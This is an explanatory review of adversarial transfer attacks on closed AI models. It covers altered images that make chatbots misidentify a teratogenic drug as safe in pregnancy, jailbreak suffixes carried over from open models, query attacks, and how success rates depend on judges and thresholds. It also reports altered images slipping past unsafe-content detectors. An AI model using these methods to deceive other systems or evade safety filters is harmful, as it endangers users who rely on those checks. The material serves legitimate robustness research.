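# Testing whether adversarial attacks transfer to AI models whose design and training are secret

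## What a transfer attack is and what a closed model hides

In a transfer attack, someone uses one AI model to build an input meant to make a different model fail. Researchers have studied these attacks since 2013, first on programs that classify images and later on chatbots. The attacks matter most when a company keeps the second model's design and training secret, because the attacker doesn't need to know either, and outsiders have little information to help them explain the result.

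*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a transfer attack with a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The researchers used CLIP, a family of public models that turn an image into a list of numbers that represent its content. They altered the photograph's pixels until CLIP's numbers for it were close to those for a picture of Natalben, a prenatal supplement. They moved each colour value by at most 32 on a scale from 0 to 255, and a person looking at the result still sees Roaccutane. Shown the altered photograph and asked whether one could take this while pregnant, ChatGPT 5.4 replied that it was generally safe. Five other models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2, gave the same answer in all five tries. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and warned against it.

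Zhang and colleagues chose their images by hand, so the case proves that such an attack can work but gives little indication of how often it does, which takes many images to measure. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested 1,000 pairs of images on each of five commercial models in August 2026. Their altered images passed for the intended other picture in 55.7% of cases on one GPT-5.6 model, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. A Gemini model was the easiest to mislead in this test, although a Gemini model was the only one to resist the attack in the Roaccutane case.

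### Terms

The altered photograph is an adversarial input, which is an input that someone has altered or written to make a model give an output that is plainly wrong or that its developer meant to prevent. A jailbreak is an adversarial input that gets a model to help with a request its developer trained it to refuse. The Roaccutane photograph is not a jailbreak, because the models broke no rule and simply misidentified the picture. Zhang and colleagues point out that training a model to refuse more requests does nothing to prevent this.

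An attacker builds the attack on one model, the surrogate (many papers say "source model"), and finally uses it on another model or deployed system, the target. The attack transfers if it succeeds on the target. In the Roaccutane case, the CLIP models were the surrogates and the chatbots were the targets. A closed model is a model that a company offers as a service while keeping its weights (the numbers set during training) secret, and usually its architecture and training as well. Targets can also be open, and much of the research measures transfer between open models, where the experimenter can look inside both.

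An attacker may want any wrong output or a specific one. Getting a specific wrong output is harder. Zhang and colleagues altered photographs of ten public figures so that a model would mistake each person for each of the others, 90 pairings in all. Four models failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, but they named the intended person in only 22% to 54%.

Transfer is easily confused with universality. An attack is universal if it works for many different requests, and it transfers if it works on a different model. An attack can be universal without transferring. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimised images to jailbreak open models that take pictures and text and answer in text. Each image worked for a wide range of harmful requests on the model it was optimised against, but had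 almost no effect on other models, of which they tried more than 40. Even an image that jailbroke eight models at once failed on every other model, except where the models were close relatives.

### What each level of access allows

An attacker with white-box access has the target model's weights and can follow its internal computations. The attacker can therefore compute a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel or piece of text slightly to push the output most strongly towards the result they want. They make that change, recompute the gradient and repeat until the attack works.

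Query access is the ability only to send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Its usefulness to an attacker depends on what the model returns. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 attacks on image classifiers, distinguishes services that return only a label, services that add confidence scores for the few most likely labels, and services that return a score for every label. Given all the scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the image and seeing how the scores change. Given only a label, a common method starts from an image that already has the desired wrong label and gradually changes it towards the original, keeping each change that preserves the label. Both are query attacks, because each new input depends on the target's earlier outputs. Caps on the number of queries, their price and the risk of being noticed limit these attacks.

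In a transfer-only attack, the attacker computes the adversarial input entirely on a surrogate, to which they have white-box access, and sends it to the target once, without querying the target first. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) assume this condition in their threat model in *Defense That Attacks*. Suya and colleagues describe a case where it arises naturally, in which a malware author wants to evade a victim's detection system but cannot access it beforehand. An attacker who trains a surrogate on their own data "relies somewhat on luck", according to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field.

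In practice the categories overlap. Suya and colleagues call an attack hybrid if it uses a surrogate and also learns from queries, for instance by training the surrogate to copy the target's answers. The Roaccutane case is also slightly ambiguous. The pixel changes came from the CLIP models alone, but Zhang and colleagues say that finding a suitable pair of pictures often takes some probing of how the target responds. An attacker who does that learns something from the target, even if the optimisation never uses the target's replies.

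### The attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as successful under a stated rule. For attacks that cause plain errors, the attempts should include only inputs that the target handled correctly beforehand. Write $C_t$ for the set of inputs that target $t$ gets right before the attack. The success rate of attacks built on surrogate $s$ is then

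$$\text{ASR}_{s \to t} = \frac{\text{number of inputs in } C_t \text{ that } t \text{ gets wrong after the attack}}{\text{number of inputs in } C_t}$$

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) uses this form for programs that spot manipulated images, because it separates failures caused by the attack from errors the detector was already making.

Counting errors the target already made can greatly inflate an attack's success rate. Suppose a target misreads 20 of 100 images before the attack and 50 after it, including the same 20. Counting all the errors gives a success rate of 50%. But the attack could cause new errors only on the 80 images the target had read correctly, and it did so on 30 of them, which is 37.5%. Without this correction, an inaccurate model would look easy to attack merely because it is inaccurate, and comparisons between targets of different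 accuracy would be unfair. The rate also depends on the judge, meaning the rule, person or model that decides whether an output counts as a success, and on the threshold the judge uses.

### From handwritten digits to chatbots

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported transfer in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. Some of the same altered images also misled networks with a different number of layers and networks trained on a separate half of the data, although one would expect such changes to exploit accidents of one network's training. The rates were often modest. In one test on handwritten digits, images altered on a network with layers of 200 units misled a network with layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, and images altered on the smaller network misled the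 larger one 6.6% of the time. Larger random noise misled neither network, so the size of the changes could not explain the errors.

Three years later Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested the idea on commercial services. They sent 800 queries to a classifier hosted by Amazon and another hosted by Google, trained a simple local model to imitate the answers, and used that model to alter images of digits. Amazon's classifier then misclassified 96.19% of the altered images and Google's 88.94%. The attack combined transfer with querying. Papernot and colleagues had also asked the two services to train the digit classifiers, so they knew the task thoroughly even if they did not know the method. People who cite these figures as proof that closed systems are vulnerable to transfer, as sometimes happens, therefore overstate them.

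Attacks on text came later because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, got around this with a gradient-guided search for strings of text that made open language models comply with harmful requests when added to the end. They ran the search on two families of open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, then tried the resulting strings on commercial chatbots with 388 harmful requests. At least one of several strings worked for 86.6% of the requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of the requests even without an attack, so the strings don't account for the whole 46.9%.

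Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, doubted that the finding was general. They tested 13 open models and reported the attack's success rate with the string minus the rate without it. Transfer was inconsistent, and the average gain was zero on three of the models, including the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Strings built on that model also failed on the 13-billion-parameter version. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little on GPT-4. They claimed only that this search does not reliably find transferable strings, and did not rule out that such strings exist.

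They also drew few conclusions from the commercial models, because the companies might have patched them against these exact strings without announcing it. Nobody outside the companies knew which filters and system prompts the models ran with.

### What a closed service may hide

A company can hide its patches and filters, and it usually keeps the architecture secret too. Many systems that accept images first pass them through an encoder, often a relative of CLIP, and then feed the encoder's output to a language model. An attack built on CLIP would presumably work better against a system with a similar encoder than against one with a very different encoder, but the attacker does not know which kind the target uses. The model's other abilities can also make an attack fail. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model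 they tested, probably because the models could read the unaltered text.

Attacks tend to transfer better when the surrogate and target have learned from similar pretraining data, the large body of material from which a model first learns. Suya and colleagues cite evidence that success drops markedly without this overlap. An indirect link might also help. Zou and colleagues suggested that their strings worked so well on the GPT models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. That remains a guess, since only people inside OpenAI could compare how both models were trained.

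After pretraining, developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and the method seems to affect how well jailbreaks transfer. In tests by Meade and colleagues, models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers resisted the strings far more than models trained only to imitate good answers. A chatbot that refuses a direct request could have had either kind of training. This training should matter much less for attacks like the one on the Roaccutane photograph, where the model has no reason to refuse.

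Before an image reaches the model, the service may resize, compress or otherwise clean it up, which can remove small, precise changes to the pixels. Jia and colleagues measured this effect by adding known processing steps in tests on six commercial models. Their attack succeeded 85.5% of the time without any added step. JPEG compression lowered that only to 80.3%, but a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, lowered it to 60.5%. An outsider who sees a low success rate on a closed service cannot tell whether the model withstood the attack or a processing step removed it first.

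A separate filter may also block a request before it reaches the model, or block the answer before it reaches the user. From outside, this can look exactly like a refusal by the model. The filter may also be easier to fool than the model. Zhang and colleagues altered ten explicit images in ten ways each, and two commercial detectors that had flagged all the originals passed all 100 altered versions.

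Finally, the target may change between tests. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), which reports attacks on several commercial models, notes that a service's outputs can depend on the provider's updates and settings, so the same model name and prompt do not guarantee the same result. It is not obvious in advance whether a change will raise or lower the success rate. Schaeffer and colleagues built an image jailbreak on an early training checkpoint of an open model, where it scored about 87.5% on their measure of harmful help. After the model had been trained for two more passes through the same data, the score fell to about 40%, not far above the roughly 30% it scored with no attack. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), by contrast, the same method's success rate was higher on the later of two successive commercial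 versions, at 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

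## Why an outsider cannot judge an attack before or after trying it

An outsider who tests a closed model has to draw every conclusion from its replies. There are five reasons to expect poor conclusions:

1. Success on a surrogate does not imply success on the target.
2. Without the target's internals, there is no measure of how near a failed attack came.
3. Every trial costs a query, and the provider may notice it.
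4. The reply comes from a whole system, not from the model alone.
5. The system may change between one trial and the next.

Outsiders can test closed models, and researchers tested more than a dozen in 2026. Together, these premises therefore cannot rule out testing, but they may show that outsiders cannot reliably predict, explain or repeat an attack's result. How much of that is true depends on how well each premise holds up against the strongest objection to it.

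### What tests on closed models found in 2026

Jia and colleagues tested 1,000 image pairs, drawing the intended pictures at random and changing no colour value by more than 16, half the limit in the Roaccutane case. They asked every target to describe the image in at most 25 words. An attempt succeeded if a judge found the description similar enough to the target's own description of the intended picture. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, from May 2026, reports a nearly identical test on earlier models. The table gives success rates for the new attack in each paper and for the best older attack on the same model.

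| Test | Closed model | Best older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published May 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 60.8% |
| Published May 2026 | Claude 4.6 | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| Published May 2026 | Claude 4.7 | 72.4% | 76.5% |
| Run August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| Run August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Run August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Run August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
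| Run August 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

On the five August models, the new attack averaged 66.7%, against 45.2% for the strongest older one. These five are also the cleaner test of transfer. Jia and colleagues had chosen their attack's settings by trying several values on six earlier commercial models, so their results on those six partly depend on the targets' replies. They did not use the August models to choose the settings, though these models come from the same three companies. *One Attack to Fool Them All*, published in September, reports an average of 77.1% for another new attack on ten commercial models, against 65.5% for the best older attack.

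All of these attacks make a model misdescribe an image, and none gets it to help with a harmful request. Image jailbreaks do attempt that, but they have mostly failed to transfer even between open models. A wrong description can still matter for safety. In the September study, when asked whether images contained a given kind of unsafe content, GPT-5.5 flagged 76.3% of the unsafe originals but only 9.1% after they were altered. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figure fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

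The gap between the last two columns shows that a low success rate can reflect weak attacks as much as a resistant model. A tester who had only the older attacks in August would have reported that GPT-5.6 Luna resisted three times out of four. Two still older attacks in the May test, Chain of Attack and AnyAttack, scored between 0% and 1% on every closed model. They also scored 3% or less on all six open models, so their failure on the closed models is little evidence that those models are robust. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* warns that a low rate from one surrogate can also hide weaknesses that other surrogates expose. Text jailbreaks showed a similar pattern in May 2026, when *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-5 resisted every earlier method tested but not the paper's new one, and that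 an outer filter caught some of the replies.

### What success on a surrogate predicts

An attack that works better on the surrogate often does not work better on the target. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, studied attacks that alter a picture and its caption so that a model no longer matches the two. In early trials, making the attack's objective more elaborate mainly raised success on the surrogate, with "little to no gain" on other models. They later simplified the usual procedure, partly by dropping one of its three stages, and transfer improved. They attribute this to overfitting, in which further optimisation past some point exploits peculiarities of the surrogate that other models lack.

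*Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) describes a starker case in malware detection. The researchers built attacks on a surrogate neural network and tried them on a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. A single-step attack transferred better than one that refines its changes over many steps, even though the multi-step attack was stronger on the surrogate. These researchers, too, attribute the result to overfitting.

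Even a good attack's success depends heavily on the target. In *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) made GPT-5 give the description they intended 88.0% of the time, but Claude 3.5 only 8.2% of the time. In the May test, the same attack scored 38.3% on GPT-5.4 and 67.1% on Claude 4.6, so the earlier result did not mean that Anthropic's models were safer in general.

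The best objection to this premise is that an outsider can still learn a good deal from surrogates and open models. The May test compared eight attacks on six open and six closed models, and the attacks ranked in the same order on all twelve. So an outsider can apparently find out which of two attacks is better by testing them on open models, without sending anything to the closed one. This result rules out the view that transfer to closed models is a matter of chance.

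However, the order of the attacks does not settle how often each one succeeds. The second-best attack in that test, by Li and colleagues, succeeded between 74.0% and 83.9% of the time on the open models, but its success rate on the closed ones ranged from 38.3% on GPT-5.4 to 87.9% on GPT-4o. An outsider who relied on the open-model results would have been roughly right about GPT-4o but would have overestimated the attack's success on GPT-5.4 by about a factor of two, and could not have known beforehand which estimate to trust. The averages are also little help to someone who cares about one particular image.

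### How near a failed attack came

Even when an attack fails, an attacker with white-box access can see how much probability the model gave to the answer they wanted and whether the last change raised it. When a closed chatbot refuses, it usually returns a polite sentence that reads much the same whether the attack almost worked or had no effect.

Outsiders do have some measure of how close an attack came, though. A model shown an altered photograph of a dog might describe a dog, a vague furry shape or the cat that the attacker intended, and the judge in these tests gives each description a similarity score between 0 and 1. Outsiders can also get a hint by trying an easier goal. Claude 3.5 rarely gave the description that Li and colleagues intended, but it was clearly not immune, since they succeeded 66.7% of the time when they tried only for a wrong description.

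Some services also return log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each of several possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, queried OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) that answered, 164, or 23%, returned log probabilities on request. These included the closed GPT-4.1 series and every available model from xAI. An outsider can sometimes use these numbers to see that the model nearly gave a different reply. The other 77% returned none, so an outsider who gets a refusal from them cannot tell how close the attack came to succeeding.

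The label alone can be enough if the attacker can query the model many times. In the label-only attacks described earlier, the attacker measures progress by the remaining distance to the original image. *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) tested several such attacks on two standard image classifiers, with a limit of about 500 queries per image. Most of the attacks fooled the classifier on all 100 test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, though some needed very visible changes.

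### A guarantee for attacks that use queries

Chistyakova and Pautov also proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker with query access will find an adversarial input within a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the attacker trains a small surrogate to copy the target's outputs on images near the original, finds a nearby input that fools the surrogate, and tries it on the target. If the input does not fool the target, the attacker adds it and the target's output to the surrogate's training data, then searches a smaller region around the failed input in the next round.

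Let $\delta$ be the radius of the first search region and $t$, a number below 1, the factor by which the region shrinks. Let $\varepsilon$ be the surrogate's margin, which is half the gap between its score for the answer it gives and its score for the runner-up, and let $\gamma$ be the fastest rate at which its scores can change as the image changes. The attack then succeeds no later than the first round $k$ for which

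$$t^{k} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta\gamma}$$

Chistyakova and Pautov set $t$ to 0.99. If the surrogate's scores could change by ten times the margin across the first region ($\delta\gamma/\varepsilon = 10$), the bound would be 230 rounds.

The proof needs three assumptions about the surrogate:

- Its scores change at a bounded rate.
- It gives the target's answer on every training example, with a margin above $\varepsilon$.
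- In every round, the attacker finds an input inside the current region that fools it.

Once the region is small enough, the surrogate cannot change its answer between the last failed input and the new one. If it gives a wrong answer on the new input, it must give the same wrong answer on the failed one. But its training made it copy the target's answer on the failed input, so the target was wrong there too.

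The theorem depends mostly on its third assumption. If a target gives the same correct answer everywhere in the region, no adversarial input exists for any method to find, so the three assumptions cannot all be true. The third fails, because a surrogate that copies this target faithfully will eventually have no adversarial inputs for the attacker to find. The theorem therefore does not show that every closed model is vulnerable. Chistyakova and Pautov say that one can check the assumptions in practice, and they name the third as one that future work should relax.

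In the experiments, the method succeeded on all 100 images in every setting, using an average of roughly 290 to 490 queries per image. On ImageNet, when the attacker saw only labels, the largest change to a colour value averaged about 39 out of 255 for one of the two classifiers, more than in any of the chatbot tests above. The proof also assumes that the target is a fixed function that answers from a fixed list of labels, whereas a chatbot writes free text, may answer the same question differently twice, and may refuse. The guarantee does not apply to a transfer-only attacker, who cannot use the target's answers to correct the surrogate.

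### What a run of failures proves

Because each trial has a cost, outsiders often have few to reason from. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of independent tries. The chance that ten tries all fail is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

An attack that succeeds 10% of the time has more than a one-in-three chance of failing ten times in a row. A tester needs 29 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Even after 100 straight failures, the true success rate could be about 3%, since an attack with that rate fails 100 times in a row in about one case in twenty. That rate may be enough for an attacker who can automate the attempts.

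Small numbers of successes are just as hard to interpret. The Roaccutane photograph misled five chatbots in all five tries, but an attack with a true success rate of 55% would succeed five times out of five about one time in twenty.

The calculation assumes independent tries, but real ones are seldom independent. Sending the same image 100 times shows how much the target's replies vary, but gives little evidence about the next image. A hundred images built on one surrogate may all fail for the same reason. The bound also applies only to the attack tested. In the May test, Chain of Attack failed on GPT-5.4 in all 1,000 attempts, which puts its success rate below about 0.3%, while the new attack in the same test reached 60.8%.

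Queries are cheap, so outsiders are largely free to run many trials when their requests look harmless. Jia and colleagues compared eight attacks on 1,000 image pairs and six commercial models, which required 48,000 descriptions of altered images. Chauvin and colleagues found a way to check an endpoint for changes every hour that would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

A provider has little reason to object to thousands of requests to describe an image, but it would presumably object to thousands of requests for help with a crime. A provider can also change what a query returns. One afternoon in September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which ruled out the one-token test that Chauvin and colleagues used there. Chauvin and colleagues also warn that a provider could learn to recognise monitoring queries and give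 consistent answers only to those. An outsider who tests openly therefore cannot be sure that other users get the same replies.

### One refusal and its rival explanations

Suppose a jailbreak that worked on a surrogate draws one refusal from a closed chatbot. All of these explanations fit:

- The target does not share the surrogate's weakness.
- The target shares it, but the attack was slightly too weak to overcome the refusal training.
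- The attack works on some tries and this was not one of them.
- The service cleaned or reformatted the input and destroyed the attack before the model received it.
- A filter blocked the request, so the model never answered.
- The model complied and a filter withheld the reply.
- The provider had already seen this attack and patched the system against it.
- A hidden instruction or a setting, such as how long the model reasons, made the difference.
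- The provider has changed the model since the attack last worked.

The possible explanations for a failed attack have different consequences. If the target lacks the weakness, the developer doesn't need to worry about this attack. If a filter withheld the reply, the model itself is vulnerable, and the same attack may work wherever the company offers that model without the filter. An outsider can repeat the attack to test whether it failed by chance, and can vary any setting that the service exposes. Testing most of the other explanations requires the provider's records.

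Changing only a model's settings can reverse the result of an attack, so a test at one setting does not show what would happen at another. *One Attack to Fool Them All* shows an altered image that failed on GPT-5.5 when the model answered directly but succeeded when the researchers turned on a high level of reasoning. Over the whole test, the attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort, though one might have expected more reasoning to expose the deception.

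Still, the whole system is often the right thing to test. Someone who wants to know whether a product is safe to use doesn't need to know which component stopped an attack. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tested altered images on GPT, Gemini and Claude models through the ordinary browser pages that customers use, and in several cases all three described the picture the attacker intended instead of the real one. These are selected examples, so they don't establish a success rate, but they do show that the attack can get past everything the companies had placed between the user and the model. Successful attacks are generally easier to interpret than failed ones, because one clear success proves that the system can be fooled, while a failed attack leaves an outsider with nine possible explanations and no way to choose among them.

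### Changes between trials

Language model providers update "the model weights, safety policies, and serving infrastructure" without changing the address customers use, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026).

Chauvin and colleagues measured how often this happens. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints from ten providers and asked for a single token in reply. Log probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because a server processes many users' requests together. So they compared averages over one day with averages over the next, flagged only large jumps, and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four of the providers about earlier cases, two did not answer and two declined to give details.

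Several facts weaken this premise. Providers commonly offer endpoints pinned to a particular version, and 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected models with public weights. None occurred on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Across all endpoints, the average was 0.86 changes a year, or about a 7% chance of a change in any given month, so the model will stay the same during most tests that take a few days. Outsiders can also watch for changes when log probabilities are unavailable. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the output text.

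These figures probably understate the problem for anyone who tests a finished product. Chauvin and colleagues counted only large shifts, and only on programming interfaces that return log probabilities. A browser chatbot has more parts that a company can alter. In 2025 xAI acknowledged three incidents in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok on the social network X, and blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Even when an outsider detects a change, the methods described here do not reveal what changed, so the outsider cannot tell whether it explains a different result.

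Results also differ when nobody has shown that the model changed. Three 2026 papers tried the same two published attacks on GPT-5.4 and on Claude 4.6, with the same 1,000 source photographs and the same limit on colour changes:

| Attack and target | May paper | September paper | October paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-v2 on GPT-5.4 | 36.9% | 46.5% | 38.3% |
| M-Attack-v2 on Claude 4.6 | 64.5% | 76.4% | 63.0% |
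| Li and colleagues' attack on GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 43.5% | 39.0% |
| Li and colleagues' attack on Claude 4.6 | 67.1% | 76.7% | 62.1% |

The May and October figures agree to within about five points, which is good agreement for tests by partly different teams. The September figures are higher in every row, by as much as 15 points. With 1,000 images per figure, random variation in the model's replies cannot plausibly explain that gap. It may come from differences between the papers, such as the surrogates they used for the older attacks. An unannounced change at both companies could also explain it, but that would be an unlikely coincidence.

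The choice of images also affects the success rate. The 85.5% that Jia and colleagues recorded without added processing steps came from 100 pairs of images per model. With 1,000 pairs, the same attack succeeded 75.0% of the time on the same six models. The images in the smaller set were probably easier, since the two older attacks also scored about ten points higher on it. That makes it less likely that the gap arose from tuning the attack to those images, although Jia and colleagues had chosen its settings with tests on 100 pairs. An outsider who ran only the smaller test could not have noticed the gap.

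## How the test set-up changes the measured success rate

The choice of images is one of several decisions that change an attack's success rate without changing the attack. A claim such as "this attack transfers 60% of the time" has no definite meaning until the tester has also fixed the attacker's goal, the judge, the number of replies collected for each input, the size of the change allowed, and what the surrogate and target share. The judge alone can account for most of the difference between reported rates. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 94.2%, 76.8%, 58.5% and 12.1% for the same attack on Claude Opus 4.6, with only the definition of success changed.

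### The attacker's goal

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared published attacks under common settings and measured how much harder it is to get a particular wrong answer than any wrong answer. They used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to create the altered images, then tested them on 13 classifiers, five with defences. An attack called BSR had an average success rate of 74.0% when any wrong label counted, but 23.6% when the classifier had to give a label chosen in advance, even though the second version ran for 300 steps instead of 10.

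Both averages overstate transfer because the 13 classifiers include ResNet-50 itself, on which BSR succeeded at least 99% of the time. Without ResNet-50, the averages fall to 71.9% and 17.2%. The overstatement is worse for attacks that hardly transfer. An attack called SU averaged 10.8% for a chosen label, but it succeeded every time on ResNet-50 and only 3.4% of the time on the other classifiers.

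Counting any wrong label as a success also includes errors the attack didn't cause. Wang and colleagues' formula counts every wrong label, even if the classifier had already mislabeled the original image. One of their targets had been trained on altered images to resist attacks. The BSR attack scored 44.8% on this target when the goal was any wrong label and 0.0% when it was a specific one chosen by the attacker. Even the weakest attacks scored close to 40% on this target, so most of the 44.8% is probably its ordinary error rate.

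Which of two attacks has the higher success rate can depend on whether the goal is any wrong label or a chosen one. On the seven undefended classifiers other than ResNet-50, an attack called OPS had an average success rate of 96.5% when any wrong label counted, compared with 85.5% for another called L2T. When the attacks had to produce a chosen label, OPS fell to 23.7% and L2T to 77.6%.

### What counts as a successful jailbreak

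A chatbot's reply to a harmful request is harder to judge than an image classifier's output, where the judge only has to compare two labels. Many tests have used the shortcut of searching the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counting the attack as a success if none appears. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, object that this detects only whether the model refused. A reply without a refusal can still be useless if it wanders off the subject, repeats the question or makes no sense.

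Suppose a target gives 100 replies, of which 60 are refusals, 25 are confused or irrelevant and 15 give real help. A search for refusal phrases gives a success rate of 40%, while a judge that assesses content gives 15%. The phrase search can also miss real successes, such as a reply that warns that something is illegal and then explains how to do it. But it is more likely to overstate the success of jailbreaks because, as Angell and colleagues note, they often make a model less capable while they weaken its refusals. The overstatement may well be worse on the target than on the surrogate, because an attack tuned to one model can confuse another, and a phrase search counts the confused replies as successful transfer.

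Angell and colleagues scored replies with the StrongREJECT judge, a language model with fixed instructions. It reads each reply alongside the original harmful request, without the wording that the jailbreak added, and scores it from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it is. A confused answer therefore scores near 0 even if it begins by agreeing to help. When a jailbreak asks for the answer in a code or an uncommon language, Angell and colleagues leave the decoding to the judge. Using one judge everywhere removes a source of disagreement between papers, although a language model can still misjudge a reply.

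### Where the judge draws the line

When a judge gives scores, testers must choose a threshold for counting an attack as a success. As in the earlier tests on closed models, Yuan and colleagues tried to make a chatbot describe a chosen picture, and GPT-4o, the judge, scored how well the description matched. The table gives success rates at four thresholds for the new attack and for M-Attack-v2, the strongest older attack. The last column covers four weaker attacks (AttackVLM, AdvDiffVLM, SSA-CWA and AnyAttack) on six closed models.

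| Similarity needed | New attack, Claude Opus 4.6 | M-Attack-v2, Claude Opus 4.6 | New attack, GPT-5.4 | Four weaker attacks, six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.3 | 94.2% | 92.2% | 75.4% | 0–9% |
| Above 0.5 | 76.8% | 64.5% | 44.5% | 0–1% |
| Above 0.7 | 58.5% | 45.4% | 26.8% | 0–1% |
| Above 0.9 | 12.1% | 6.5% | 3.8% | 0% |

The four attacks with zeros in the last column had already failed at a threshold of 0.5, so the strict threshold doesn't explain those zeros. The threshold matters far more for the strong attacks, and it changes how large an advance the new attack seems to be. On Claude Opus 4.6, the new attack leads M-Attack-v2 by 2 points at the loosest threshold and 12 points at 0.5, and at 0.9 it succeeds almost twice as often. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it leads by 1.5 points at 0.5 but trails by 3.1 points at 0.7.

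None of the four thresholds suits every test. The instructions to GPT-4o describe scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar", so a threshold of 0.3 accepts descriptions of a different subject. Scores near 1 require almost the same meaning, and two accurate descriptions of one photograph might not reach 0.9. The usual threshold of 0.5 roughly means that the chatbot named the subject the attacker intended. That is a reasonable test of whether the attack made the chatbot misidentify the picture, but a poor one if the attacker needs it to report a particular detail, such as the name on a medicine packet.

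Yuan and colleagues also replaced the similarity score with a search for up to three keywords from the description of the chosen picture. On Claude Opus 4.6, the new attack produced at least one keyword in 92% of cases, most of the keywords in 76% and all of them in 28%. The 76% figure is close to the success rate at a similarity threshold of 0.5, which is some evidence that GPT-4o's scores are not arbitrary.

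### How many replies the tester collects

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same jailbreak can fail once and work the next time. Turning the randomness down does not fully solve this. Angell and colleagues cite evidence that two versions of GPT-4 gave different replies to the same input even at the setting that should have made replies repeatable, so they collected ten replies to every input and summarised the judge's scores in two ways.

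Let $p$ be the harmful request, $r_1, \dots, r_m$ the model's replies to the jailbreak made from it, and $J(p, r_j)$ the judge's score for reply $r_j$. The two summaries are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} J(p, r_j) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \delta = \max_{1 \le j \le m} J(p, r_j)$$

with $m = 10$. Angell and colleagues call the mean, $\mu$, the jailbreak's strength and the maximum, $\delta$, its success. When they asked whether strength on a surrogate predicts success on a target, they counted the target as jailbroken if $\delta$ was at least 0.5.

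Suppose a jailbreak's ten replies score 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and a score of 0.5 counts as a success. The jailbreak is weak if judged by its mean of 0.13 but successful if judged by its maximum of 0.9. A tester who collected only one reply would record a failure nine times out of ten. A second jailbreak that scored 0.4 on every reply would have a mean about three times as high, yet it would count as a failure because no reply reached 0.5.

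The maximum suits an attacker who can ask repeatedly and recognise a useful answer. The mean says more about what happens when someone asks once. A paper that reports only one of them leaves the other unknown, and nobody can work it out from the overall rate. Take an attack that succeeds on 5% of single replies. If every input has the same 5% chance on each independent reply, the share of inputs with at least one success in ten is

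$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

But if the attack always works on 5% of the inputs and never on the rest, the measured success rate stays at 5% however many replies the tester collects. Counting a request as broken when any of several attacks works has the same effect as taking the maximum. Zou and colleagues calculated their 86.6% success rate on GPT-3.5 this way.

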